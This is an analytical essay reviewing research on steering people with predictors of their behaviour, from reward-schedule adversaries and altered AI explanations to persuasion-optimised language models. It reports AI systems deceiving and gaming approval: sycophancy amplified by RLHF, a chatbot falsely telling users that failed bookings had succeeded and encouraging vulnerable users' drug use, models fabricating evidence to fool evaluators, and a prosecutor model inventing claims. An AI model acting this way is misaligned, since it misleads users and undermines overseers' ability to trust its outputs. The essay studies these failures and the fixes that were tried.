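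Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards, shows why hiding rewards works. A Q-learner keeps an estimate V of what each square is worth. After it chooses a square and receives a reward r of 1 or 0, it updates the estimate for that square only:

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the speed of learning. It chooses the target with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_target − V_other))),

where β is how strongly it favours the higher estimate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) uses a closely related model for a similar task, with α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and starting estimates of 0.5. With these values, one rewarded try of the target raises its estimate to 0.75, and one unrewarded try of the other square lowers that estimate to 0.25. The learner now chooses the target 78% of the time. However many rewards the adversary places on the other square, its estimate stays at 0.25 until the learner tries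 it again.

A predictor can be fairly accurate in such a task and still be useless to an adversary. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* also describes a model that picks an option at random and then mostly repeats it. This model predicts people's choices reasonably well, but it does not behave like people when it plays the task by itself. Rewards have no effect on it, so every reward schedule would work equally well for an adversary trained against it. To steer people, an adversary needs to predict how their choices would change if it changed the rewards.

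### Does a better model steer people better?

An adversary built for the wrong model does much worse. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learners, then ran each adversary against the other's opponent. Dan and Loewenstein, who designed the task with the two squares, had already run similar simulations with Q-learners in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). For the wrong model, they used CATIE, which combines several habits, such as repeating a choice, following trends and exploring. Some of their programs reacted to each choice, and others fixed all the rewards in advance. The percentages are the share of choices that went to the target.

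| Simulated chooser | Type of program | Built for the right model | Built for the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Reacts to choices | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| Q-learner (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Reacts to choices | 73.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Reacts to choices | 70% | 52% |
| Q-learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Fixed in advance | 64% | 53% |

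Dan and Loewenstein also tried a rule of thumb that puts all of the target's rewards at the start and all of the other square's rewards at the end. This gave 55%, slightly more than a schedule optimised for the wrong model.

Nobody knew which model matched real people's behaviour closely enough, so Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition. Researchers could submit a static schedule, with every reward fixed in advance, or a dynamic one that reacted to the participant. They could base the schedule on a quantitative model, which the organisers call choice engineering, or on psychological principles and intuition, which they call choice architecture. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, giving each person one entry and assigning more people to the entries that were doing well.

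Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering won. According to the researchers' press release, AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition alone. CATIE schedules had done badly in the earlier simulations because the simulated choosers were Q-learners. The ranking reversed with real people, presumably because CATIE describes their choices better than Q-learning does.

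But CATIE's lead over the best intuitive schedule was probably small. In *Behind RaCaS*, a competitor describes a static schedule that their team designed by intuition. It put most of the target's rewards early and placed the other square's rewards on trials just after a payout, when people seldom switch. People chose the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result of the winning static schedule.

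The same team also wrote a dynamic program, RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that people chose its target 69.8% of the time, more than for any other entry and about five percentage points above the best static schedule. Choice engineering therefore won only among static schedules, where a quantitative model produced the best entry. RaCaS, which was built on a psychological hunch, had the highest score overall. But it had the advantage of reacting to each person's choices, so the two results do not settle which approach is better.

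The hunch came from testing static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. RaCaS therefore rewards clicks on the target in a pattern people can work out. At first it rewards every second click, then every third, and by the middle of the session every fifth. If the participant tries the other square, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. RaCaS places the other square's rewards on trials when the participant should be following the pattern, and assigns the rest at the end.

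RaCaS has no fitted network, yet its 69.8% nearly matches the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues got under the same rules, in a separate experiment with different people. Steering this strong therefore does not require a detailed predictor. The designers of RaCaS did predict that people would stick with a pattern they thought they had discovered, but this was a general prediction that they got from talking to colleagues. The advantage of a fitted predictor is that nobody needs to have such an idea. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary found its tactics by trial and error against the predictor, and they could apply the same method to very different tasks.

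RaCaS participants earned about 25 cents on average, no more than the expected earnings from clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the others. The loss is tiny, but they were all trying to earn as much as they could, and they didn't know the program was working against that goal.

### Who resists

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues modelled the task with two options and a second task using networks of only four memory cells. Networks this small make it possible to map the fixed point that a person's modelled preference drifts towards when the same event, such as an unrewarded choice of one option, keeps happening. In the task with two options, the adversary moved this point from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, which is equivalent to raising the probability of choosing one option from 44% to 75%.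 George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern of a person's choices, rather than pushing each choice separately.

They classify 36% of people as resistant. These people were almost indifferent at the start, though one might expect them to have strongly preferred the other option. People without a preference may resist because they keep trying both options and so find some of the hidden rewards. The result for evenly divided choices under RaCaS would fit this explanation, but it doesn't establish the direction of causation.

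People's behaviour before the manipulation also predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. This figure may overstate how well susceptibility can be forecast, because if susceptibility means change from the starting point, random error in measuring that point produces a negative correlation by itself. But if even part of the relationship is real, a manipulator could use it to identify the easiest targets in advance. George and colleagues want to use the same models defensively, by fitting one to each user's record and flagging preferences that drift outside the normal range.

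### One predictor, two goals

Another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that the same predictor can serve different purposes. They used a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as they like. Here people were the investors and a program was the trustee. The researchers fitted a predictor to the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that returned random shares. They then used it to train two programs, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

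The selfish program began with generous repayments, sometimes 75% of what it had received, to persuade cautious investors to send more. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair program. Against 155 other people, the fair program left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did.

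The fair program also had to steer people. An investor who sends only 4 units keeps 16, and the trustee receives 12, so no repayment can make them equal. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. The fair program therefore made generous repayments early on to encourage larger investments. Like the selfish program, it deliberately influenced investors without telling them, but probably few of them would object to the result.

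The method can also work without any information about the individual. In a third experiment, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. An adversary trained on a model of 770 people chose when the rare symbols would appear, without data on how each participant was responding. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert to them. The effect was modest because the adversary controlled only the order of the symbols.

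### Changing an AI's explanations

The experiment most like the reviewer's case is in Li and Yin (2024), *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. They received an AI's recommendation and an explanation, which was a set of scores for how much each feature, such as a person's age or occupation, counted for or against the recommendation.

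For each task, Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of between 42 and 80 people. It predicted a participant's decision from the case x, the AI's recommendation m and the explanation e. They then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision d:

e* = argmax P(d | x, m, e).

This has the same form as the planner that picks the draft with the highest chance of approval. The search starts from random scores and adjusts them step by step to raise the predicted probability of d. The recommendation stays the same, and the scores must still support it on balance, but they need not reflect how the AI reached it.

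To simulate an attacker, Li and Yin chose targets that would make people's decisions unfair. They tried to steer participants toward predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, and that men had high incomes and women had low ones. They measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often participants wrongly expected Black and white defendants to reoffend. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on at least one such measure in each of the tasks on income, reoffending and biased text. The evidence for toxic text was weaker.

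Li and Yin then used the same predictors to help people. They set the target to the best decision according to a method for combining human and AI judgments. People's accuracy rose significantly on the same three tasks. It did not rise on the toxic text task, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

The predictors were not especially accurate, ranging from 65% for biased text to 79% for reoffending, but even the weakest was good enough to be used to shift decisions in both directions. A search can work despite some wrong predictions, as long as it is right more often than not about which changes to an explanation make the desired decision more likely.

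Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as ordinary ones, whether the alterations were harmful or helpful. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings support this for people who have no reason to be suspicious, but participants who knew that some explanations were false might have checked more carefully. Still, people who rely on an AI's explanation to catch its mistakes are poorly protected if someone has optimised that explanation using a model of how they make decisions.

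### Images computed on artificial networks

By slightly adjusting the pixels in a picture, an attacker can make an image classifier label a bear as a truck, though most people see only a bear with some noise. Researchers use the classifier itself to search for these changes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed that such images can also bias people who have very little time to look, although researchers had long assumed that people were immune.

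Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two slightly altered versions of the same picture and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment neither picture showed a cat. Even when each colour value could change by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in computing the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

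An effect of two percentage points is small, but it seems real. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed the same pair of pictures and asked about a different category, people's answers changed in the predicted direction, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted picture. People made few mistakes when they had to identify a single altered picture. The researchers worry that small biases could matter if someone applied them automatically to a very large population, but they did not test whether altering pictures can affect a judgment like how trustworthy a politician looks.

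Experiments that make people choose from a fixed list of answers also warrant caution. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed an earlier study of strange patterns that networks confidently classify as familiar objects. In two of the earlier study's experiments, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But because there were 48 labels to choose from, a participant had to match the network on only two of 48 images to be counted in that 90%. On average, participants agreed with the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance.

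Dujmović and colleagues then varied the alternative labels. One image contains a bright orange curve, which the network classifies as a volcano. When the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all contain such a curve, people had little reason to prefer the volcano. Across ten images, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% with similarly plausible ones, barely above the 25% expected by chance. These images were abstract patterns rather than slightly altered photographs, so the result doesn't refute Veerabadran and colleagues' finding. But it shows that much of the apparent agreement can come from the options an experimenter offers.

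Much larger effects are possible with networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared these with ordinary networks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. Changes to the pictures computed on ordinary networks hardly affected their choices. When changes of the same overall size were computed on the more resistant networks, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes meant only to stop people recognising the original animal succeeded about 90% of the time.

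These changes were far larger than 2 steps out of 255. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest changes in this experiment averaged about 8% of the range, or 20 steps out of 255. The changes often added recognisable features of the new animal, but they were also unusually efficient at altering what people saw. Blending in part of a real photograph of the intended animal, within the same limit on size, had no such effect.

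Both kinds of network can classify ordinary photographs, so a test on such photographs might not show which kind can be used to steer people. That depends on whether people respond as the network predicts to the unusual pictures that a search finds. The resistant networks predict these responses better, though people still needed about twice as much change to the pictures as those networks did. In this case, making the network more like a person also made it more useful for influencing people.

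The classifiers in these experiments learned from labelled photographs, not from people's responses to altered ones. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers instead asked people whether generated pictures were digits, fitted a predictor to the answers, and used it to guide an image generator. With this and a second method, they produced 19,952 pictures in which people tend to see different digits, and collected 123,000 judgments from 246 people.

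### From simple choices to conversation

Conversation is harder to search for reasons beyond the number of things one can say. The task with two squares allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules, roughly the number of ten-word sequences one can make from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The adversary could handle so many possibilities because each move was one of only four and the predictor had been trained on tens of thousands of choices in almost identical situations. Few conversations resemble each other that closely, so a predictor fitted to a reviewer's past verdicts would have to forecast verdicts on arguments unlike any in its training data.

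The participants also learned about the squares only from the program that was steering them, and they never found out what the other square would have paid. A reviewer can test a safety rule, ask a colleague or put off the decision. The reviewer also has more at stake than a few cents, and so may think harder. But language offers many more means of influence than reward timing, such as reasons, flattery and false statements. The laboratory results therefore do not set an upper or lower limit on how far a conversation could move the reviewer.

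*Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that tries to persuade a decision maker to accept a series of deals by choosing one of several written reviews to send in each round. The program uses one model to predict the decision maker's next action and another to predict its own future payoff, and it searches ahead through possible continuations of the game. It can only choose from reviews that already exist. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) studied actual conversations and found that manipulative AI agents shifted people's ratings of their options in financial and emotional decisions. This shows that such agents can influence people, but to learn how much of that influence comes from prediction, researchers would have to compare agents that differ only in how well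 they predict the listener.

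## What happens when language models are optimised for predicted human reactions?

Developers usually train commercial chatbots by optimising them against a predictor of human judgment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model trained on a large amount of text and trains it further to imitate good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

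One of these signals is usually a reward model that developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set it out, gives every answer y a score r(y). Fitting adjusts the scores until

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

matches the recorded choices as well as possible. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted preference is 50%, and if A scores 1 point more than B, it is 73%. The choices come from many people, so the score predicts what an average rater would prefer. Training against this score usually includes the KL penalty described earlier, and the result reaches everyone who uses the chatbot.

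Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues work out when this training makes it more common. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If β is again the weight of the KL penalty, training raises the share of endorsing answers by

Cov(g(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / average of exp(r(y)/β),

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the original model's answers. Suppose that the original model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and that endorsing answers all score 1 point more than correcting ones. With β = 1, the best possible trained model endorses the belief 40% of the time, and with β = 1/3 it does so 83% of the time. A model that started at 1% would reach 3% and 17%.

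In the experiments, score gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the gap predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. The gap comes from raters who prefer to be agreed with, and optimisation amplifies it.

### Choosing the reply most likely to change a mind

A reward model can also predict persuasion directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In later studies, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each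 turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted change.

This is best-of-n sampling tested on real people. It also comes close to isolating what prediction adds, because the researchers could compare the same language model with and without the reward model. For two openly available Llama models, the reward model increased opinion change by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

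The gain was much smaller for the leading commercial models of early 2025. It averaged 0.6 points across two studies, one of which found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write such similar candidates that the reward model has little to choose between. They also think the method could do better, because at each turn it chose only among candidates that followed the same persuasion strategy. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible, which is about as much as the reward model added at its best.

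Knowing more about the individual helped little. The researchers tried giving the persuading model a person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal data such as age, education, party and ideology, and giving the reward model such data too. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. But even without the extra data, the reward model's input included everything the participant had written during the conversation. The result therefore shows that a profile adds little to a conversation, but not that predicting individuals is useless for persuading them.

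The reward model also reduced the share of the Llama models' claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate, by 2.2 percentage points. The reward did not depend on truth, but the false claims don't seem to have persuaded people by being false. The replies the reward model selected contained more checkable claims, and across the experiments, conversations with more claims were more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that the errors are a by-product of packing in more information. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to persuade best, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

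How persuasive a model becomes also depends on which reaction the predictor is trained to predict. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how several stages of training affected a model's ability to change people's attitudes. The results supported only one of the study's hypotheses, that training a model to imitate persuasive text would increase attitude change, which rose from 0.103 to 0.178. One explanation it offers for the unsupported hypotheses is that preference training rewards whichever of two responses is preferred, which may not be the one that changes more minds. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because it predicted opinion change directly.

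### Winning over simulated audiences

Collecting 56,000 conversations is expensive, so some researchers use a language model to simulate the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, compared two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the version that the majority preferred. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

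The trained models mostly won more often than the untrained ones, and harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, though the absolute rates were often low. In the strongest result, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against posts from the untrained model, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

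But deception and success did not always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With one training method, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.4% of its sales pitches, up from 0.9%, yet its sales barely improved. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so some of what Llama learned from simulated customers worked on real ones.

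A second version of the training taught the model to predict what each simulated person would think of the messages, as well as to imitate the winners. Comparing the two versions directly tests whether learning to predict an audience makes a model more manipulative. The added prediction training made the models somewhat more successful on average, though not on every task. Its effect on harmful content varied, and El and Zou describe the two methods as producing similar amounts on average. Most of the harm therefore appeared even without explicit training in prediction.

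*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where fabrication is easier to detect. A language model plays the prosecutor in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. It receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to persuade another language model, which plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each turn. The prosecutor is rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability and is not told to lie.

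The smaller of two models was trained for 100 steps against a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% chance of conviction. After training, it raised that chance by 86 percentage points instead of 49, and made more than six fabricated claims per trial instead of about one. Almost every trial against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% against a neutral one. The fabrication carried over to other tasks, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Wei and colleagues examined 42 tactics and found that misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief and false information were among those most closely associated with larger shifts. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of achieving them.

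Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether false claims the models had made were true. As training continued, the models got worse at recognising that the same claims were false, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. This matters for definitions of manipulation that require intent, because a model may mislead a juror with a claim it would classify as true.

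It is less clear how much these tactics would influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants. Some talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model given a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The number of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Together with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that added fabrication did not persuade people, this suggests that simulated jurors may be easier to influence with false claims than real people are. If so, a developer who trained a model against simulated jurors could make it more dishonest without making it correspondingly more persuasive to real people.

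### Drifting towards flattery

An update to GPT-4o that reached all users by 25 April 2025 made the model praise users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings came from users in general, though the chatbot's memory of individual users sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

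OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update largely because the small group of users who tried it responded well. It was therefore using users' approval both to train the model and to check whether the training had worked, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass.

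An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour from the same kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some gave good ratings if it encouraged them to give in.

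When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, many of which suggested that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without such explicit hints. The model was never told to target anyone, but it could earn the highest possible reward only by treating the two groups differently. It scored no differently from the original model on a standard sycophancy test, presumably because few of the test's prompts resembled those from the 2%.

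This is the clearest case here of training that exploits differences between individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, who reveal a lot about themselves. A model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. However, the experiment used simulated user feedback, and the researchers concede that some of it was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small vulnerable group if that group gives high ratings to harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show how many people would give such ratings.

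### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had real people judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, though the outputs were hardly more often correct.

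Training the models with a reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%. With a reward model fitted to general preferences, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. Nobody had told the models to mislead evaluators, and the models had no information about them as individuals, so they could only have learned tactics that work on people in general.

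Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training Wen and colleagues had presented as standard practice was not standard. Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages so short that they no longer contained the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the passages. As a result, the language model usually couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

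The newer model contributed to this reversal. When Chandna and colleagues used it with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not run new tests with people. The programming experiment also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of its effect. In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that shortening text is common in practice and that they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who have no time to check it.

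I think the critique refutes the claim that ordinary training produces this result by default, at least for the question-answering task. But it leaves standing the narrower finding that arguments optimised only to sound convincing misled evaluators who had the passage in front of them. A predictor that can't check an answer may therefore be able to find arguments that fool people who can check it but are short of time.

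### Is the reward at fault, or the prediction?

In three of these cases someone asked the system to persuade, and in the other three it drifted towards influencing people while pursuing approval.

| Case | What the system was for | Whose reactions the reward reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuading people of a stance | The person in the conversation, sometimes with personal data |
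| El and Zou | Winning customers, voters or readers truthfully | A majority of 20 simulated people |
| Wei and colleagues | Winning a conviction | A generic simulated juror, neutral or stubborn |
| OpenAI | General assistance | ChatGPT users in general |
| Williams and colleagues | Therapy, bookings and advice | Simulated users whom the model could tell apart |
| Wen and colleagues | Answering questions and writing programs | An average evaluator |

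A defender of prediction could argue that the problem in all these cases was the reward, not the ability to predict people. The developers rewarded approval or persuasion but also wanted other qualities, such as honesty, and training produced what they had rewarded. On this view, the remedy is a better reward, and developers don't need to remove any of the system's knowledge of people.

Wei and colleagues' attempts to repair their prosecutor support this view. They kept the simulated juror but subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic that another language model detected. This reduced the number of such tactics per trial by 55% to 72% compared with the start of training, depending on the model and its starting point, though the prosecutor's persuasiveness also increased much less. Teaching the model about the tactics without changing the reward worked badly. Giving it definitions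 of the forbidden tactics and examples of honest persuasion helped at first, but the benefit faded during training. Sometimes the model's written reasoning correctly listed the forbidden tactics, and its next argument used them anyway. Training it to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at that task but barely changed how many misaligned tactics it used.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, and these models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar fix for sycophancy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from becoming more common than in the original model. This is good evidence that a system's disposition to manipulate depends heavily on what its developers reward.

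But in ordinary chatbot training, the reward model is itself the prediction of human approval, so developers can't correct the reward while still optimising for predicted approval. They have to add something that does not come from predicted approval, such as a penalty, a test or an answer key. A more accurate reward model would probably have helped in Wen and colleagues' original question-answering experiment, where the reward model was not given the passage, but it would not help where the raters themselves prefer flattery.

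Added safeguards can also miss some kinds of manipulation. Wei and colleagues' penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or misleading claims. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. In the therapy setting, mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Optimising for predicted approval combined with an imperfect filter will tend to find manipulation that the filter misses.

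The defence also assumes that the person choosing the reward wants to avoid steering people. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward was sound from the persuader's point of view, since it measured the opinion change that the persuader wanted. Using this reward made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. A better reward would change what such a system is disposed to do, but anyone with the reward model and the language model would still have the capacity to steer people.

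Finally, the best repairs relied on knowing the right answer. The reading questions had answer keys, the programs had tests, and the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence to check its claims against. The reviewer in the opening case has none of these for a new safety rule, and the company asked for a human review because nobody had a better way to tell whether the rule works. If the company trains its AI on the reviewer's approval, it has no independent measure of soundness to include in the reward, and it may not notice when approval and soundness differ.

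## Does a prediction stay accurate when inputs are chosen to exploit it?

Searching for the input with the highest predicted score tends to turn up inputs unlike those the predictor learned from. A model might forecast a reviewer's verdicts on last year's drafts very well and still be wrong about the one draft in ten thousand that it scores highest. If so, a predictor gives less control over people than its accuracy on ordinary inputs suggests.

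Suppose the predictor has learned that the reviewer tends to approve drafts that list many tests. A hard search might return a draft with three hundred pointless tests, which the predictor scores at 0.99 but the reviewer rejects. The attempt to steer the reviewer fails because the search has exploited a flaw in the predictor. If the search instead finds an unsound draft that the reviewer would approve, like the top one in the pool of 1,000 drafts, the flaw is in the reviewer's judgment and steering succeeds.

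Research on over-optimised reward models mostly measures flaws in the predictor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a large reward model in place of human judges, so whatever that model scores highly counts as good. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out cases where the judges themselves are wrong, such as when a robot hand trained with human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Both kinds of flaw harm a developer who wants sound drafts, but the predictor's errors also help protect the reviewer from being steered.

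### How much influence survives the errors

Let a draft's true effect be how far it moves the reviewer towards approval, compared with an average draft. Suppose that

predicted effect = true effect + error,

where the true effect and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among drafts with a predicted effect of s, the average true effect is

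s × Var(true effect) / (Var(true effect) + Var(error)),

which here is s/2. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves this formula and calls the shortfall regressional Goodhart. A high score is partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the reviewer.

Predicted effects have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the draft with the highest predicted effect out of 100 has a predicted effect of about 3.5 and a true effect of about 1.8, on average. With 10,000 drafts, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The true effect is only half the predicted effect, but it keeps growing as more drafts are searched.

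A perfect predictor would find a draft with a true effect of 2.5 among the same 100. Someone with the flawed predictor can match that by searching about 3,000 drafts, which is easy if a language model writes them. Even much larger errors only slow the search down. If the error's variance is four times that of the true effect, only a fifth of the predicted effect is real, but the draft ranked highest among 100 still has a true effect of 1.1. This helps explain how Li and Yin could shift people's decisions with a predictor that was right only 65% of the time. In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, about three quarters of the predicted shift carried over from simulated to real people, which looks like a milder case of the same overprediction.

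### When the largest errors win

These results depend on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that on one draft in a thousand, the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1.

| Drafts searched | Predicted effect, normal errors | True effect, normal errors | True effect with rare misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
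| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 drafts, misfires seldom matter. Among 10,000 drafts there are about ten misfires, roughly half of which raise the score, and one of these almost always gets the highest score. Because misfires are unrelated to how persuasive a draft is, the top-scoring draft is on average about as persuasive as one picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with much heavier tails than the true effects, and are independent of those effects, then selecting drafts with ever higher scores eventually yields drafts whose true effects are no better than average.

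A KL penalty does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting a predictor's errors. A model that writes a draft scoring one million once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average score by 10, while its output stays almost the same. If errors are heavy-tailed, the original model already produces such drafts often enough that making them slightly more common barely increases the divergence. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and light-tailed, the true effect can grow without limit as the penalty weakens.

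They then tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A directed search for high-scoring strings found one only about 1.9 points above the average, which a language model would practically never write. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it could have missed much larger errors. Still, these tests give little support to the hope that wild errors will protect people from manipulation.

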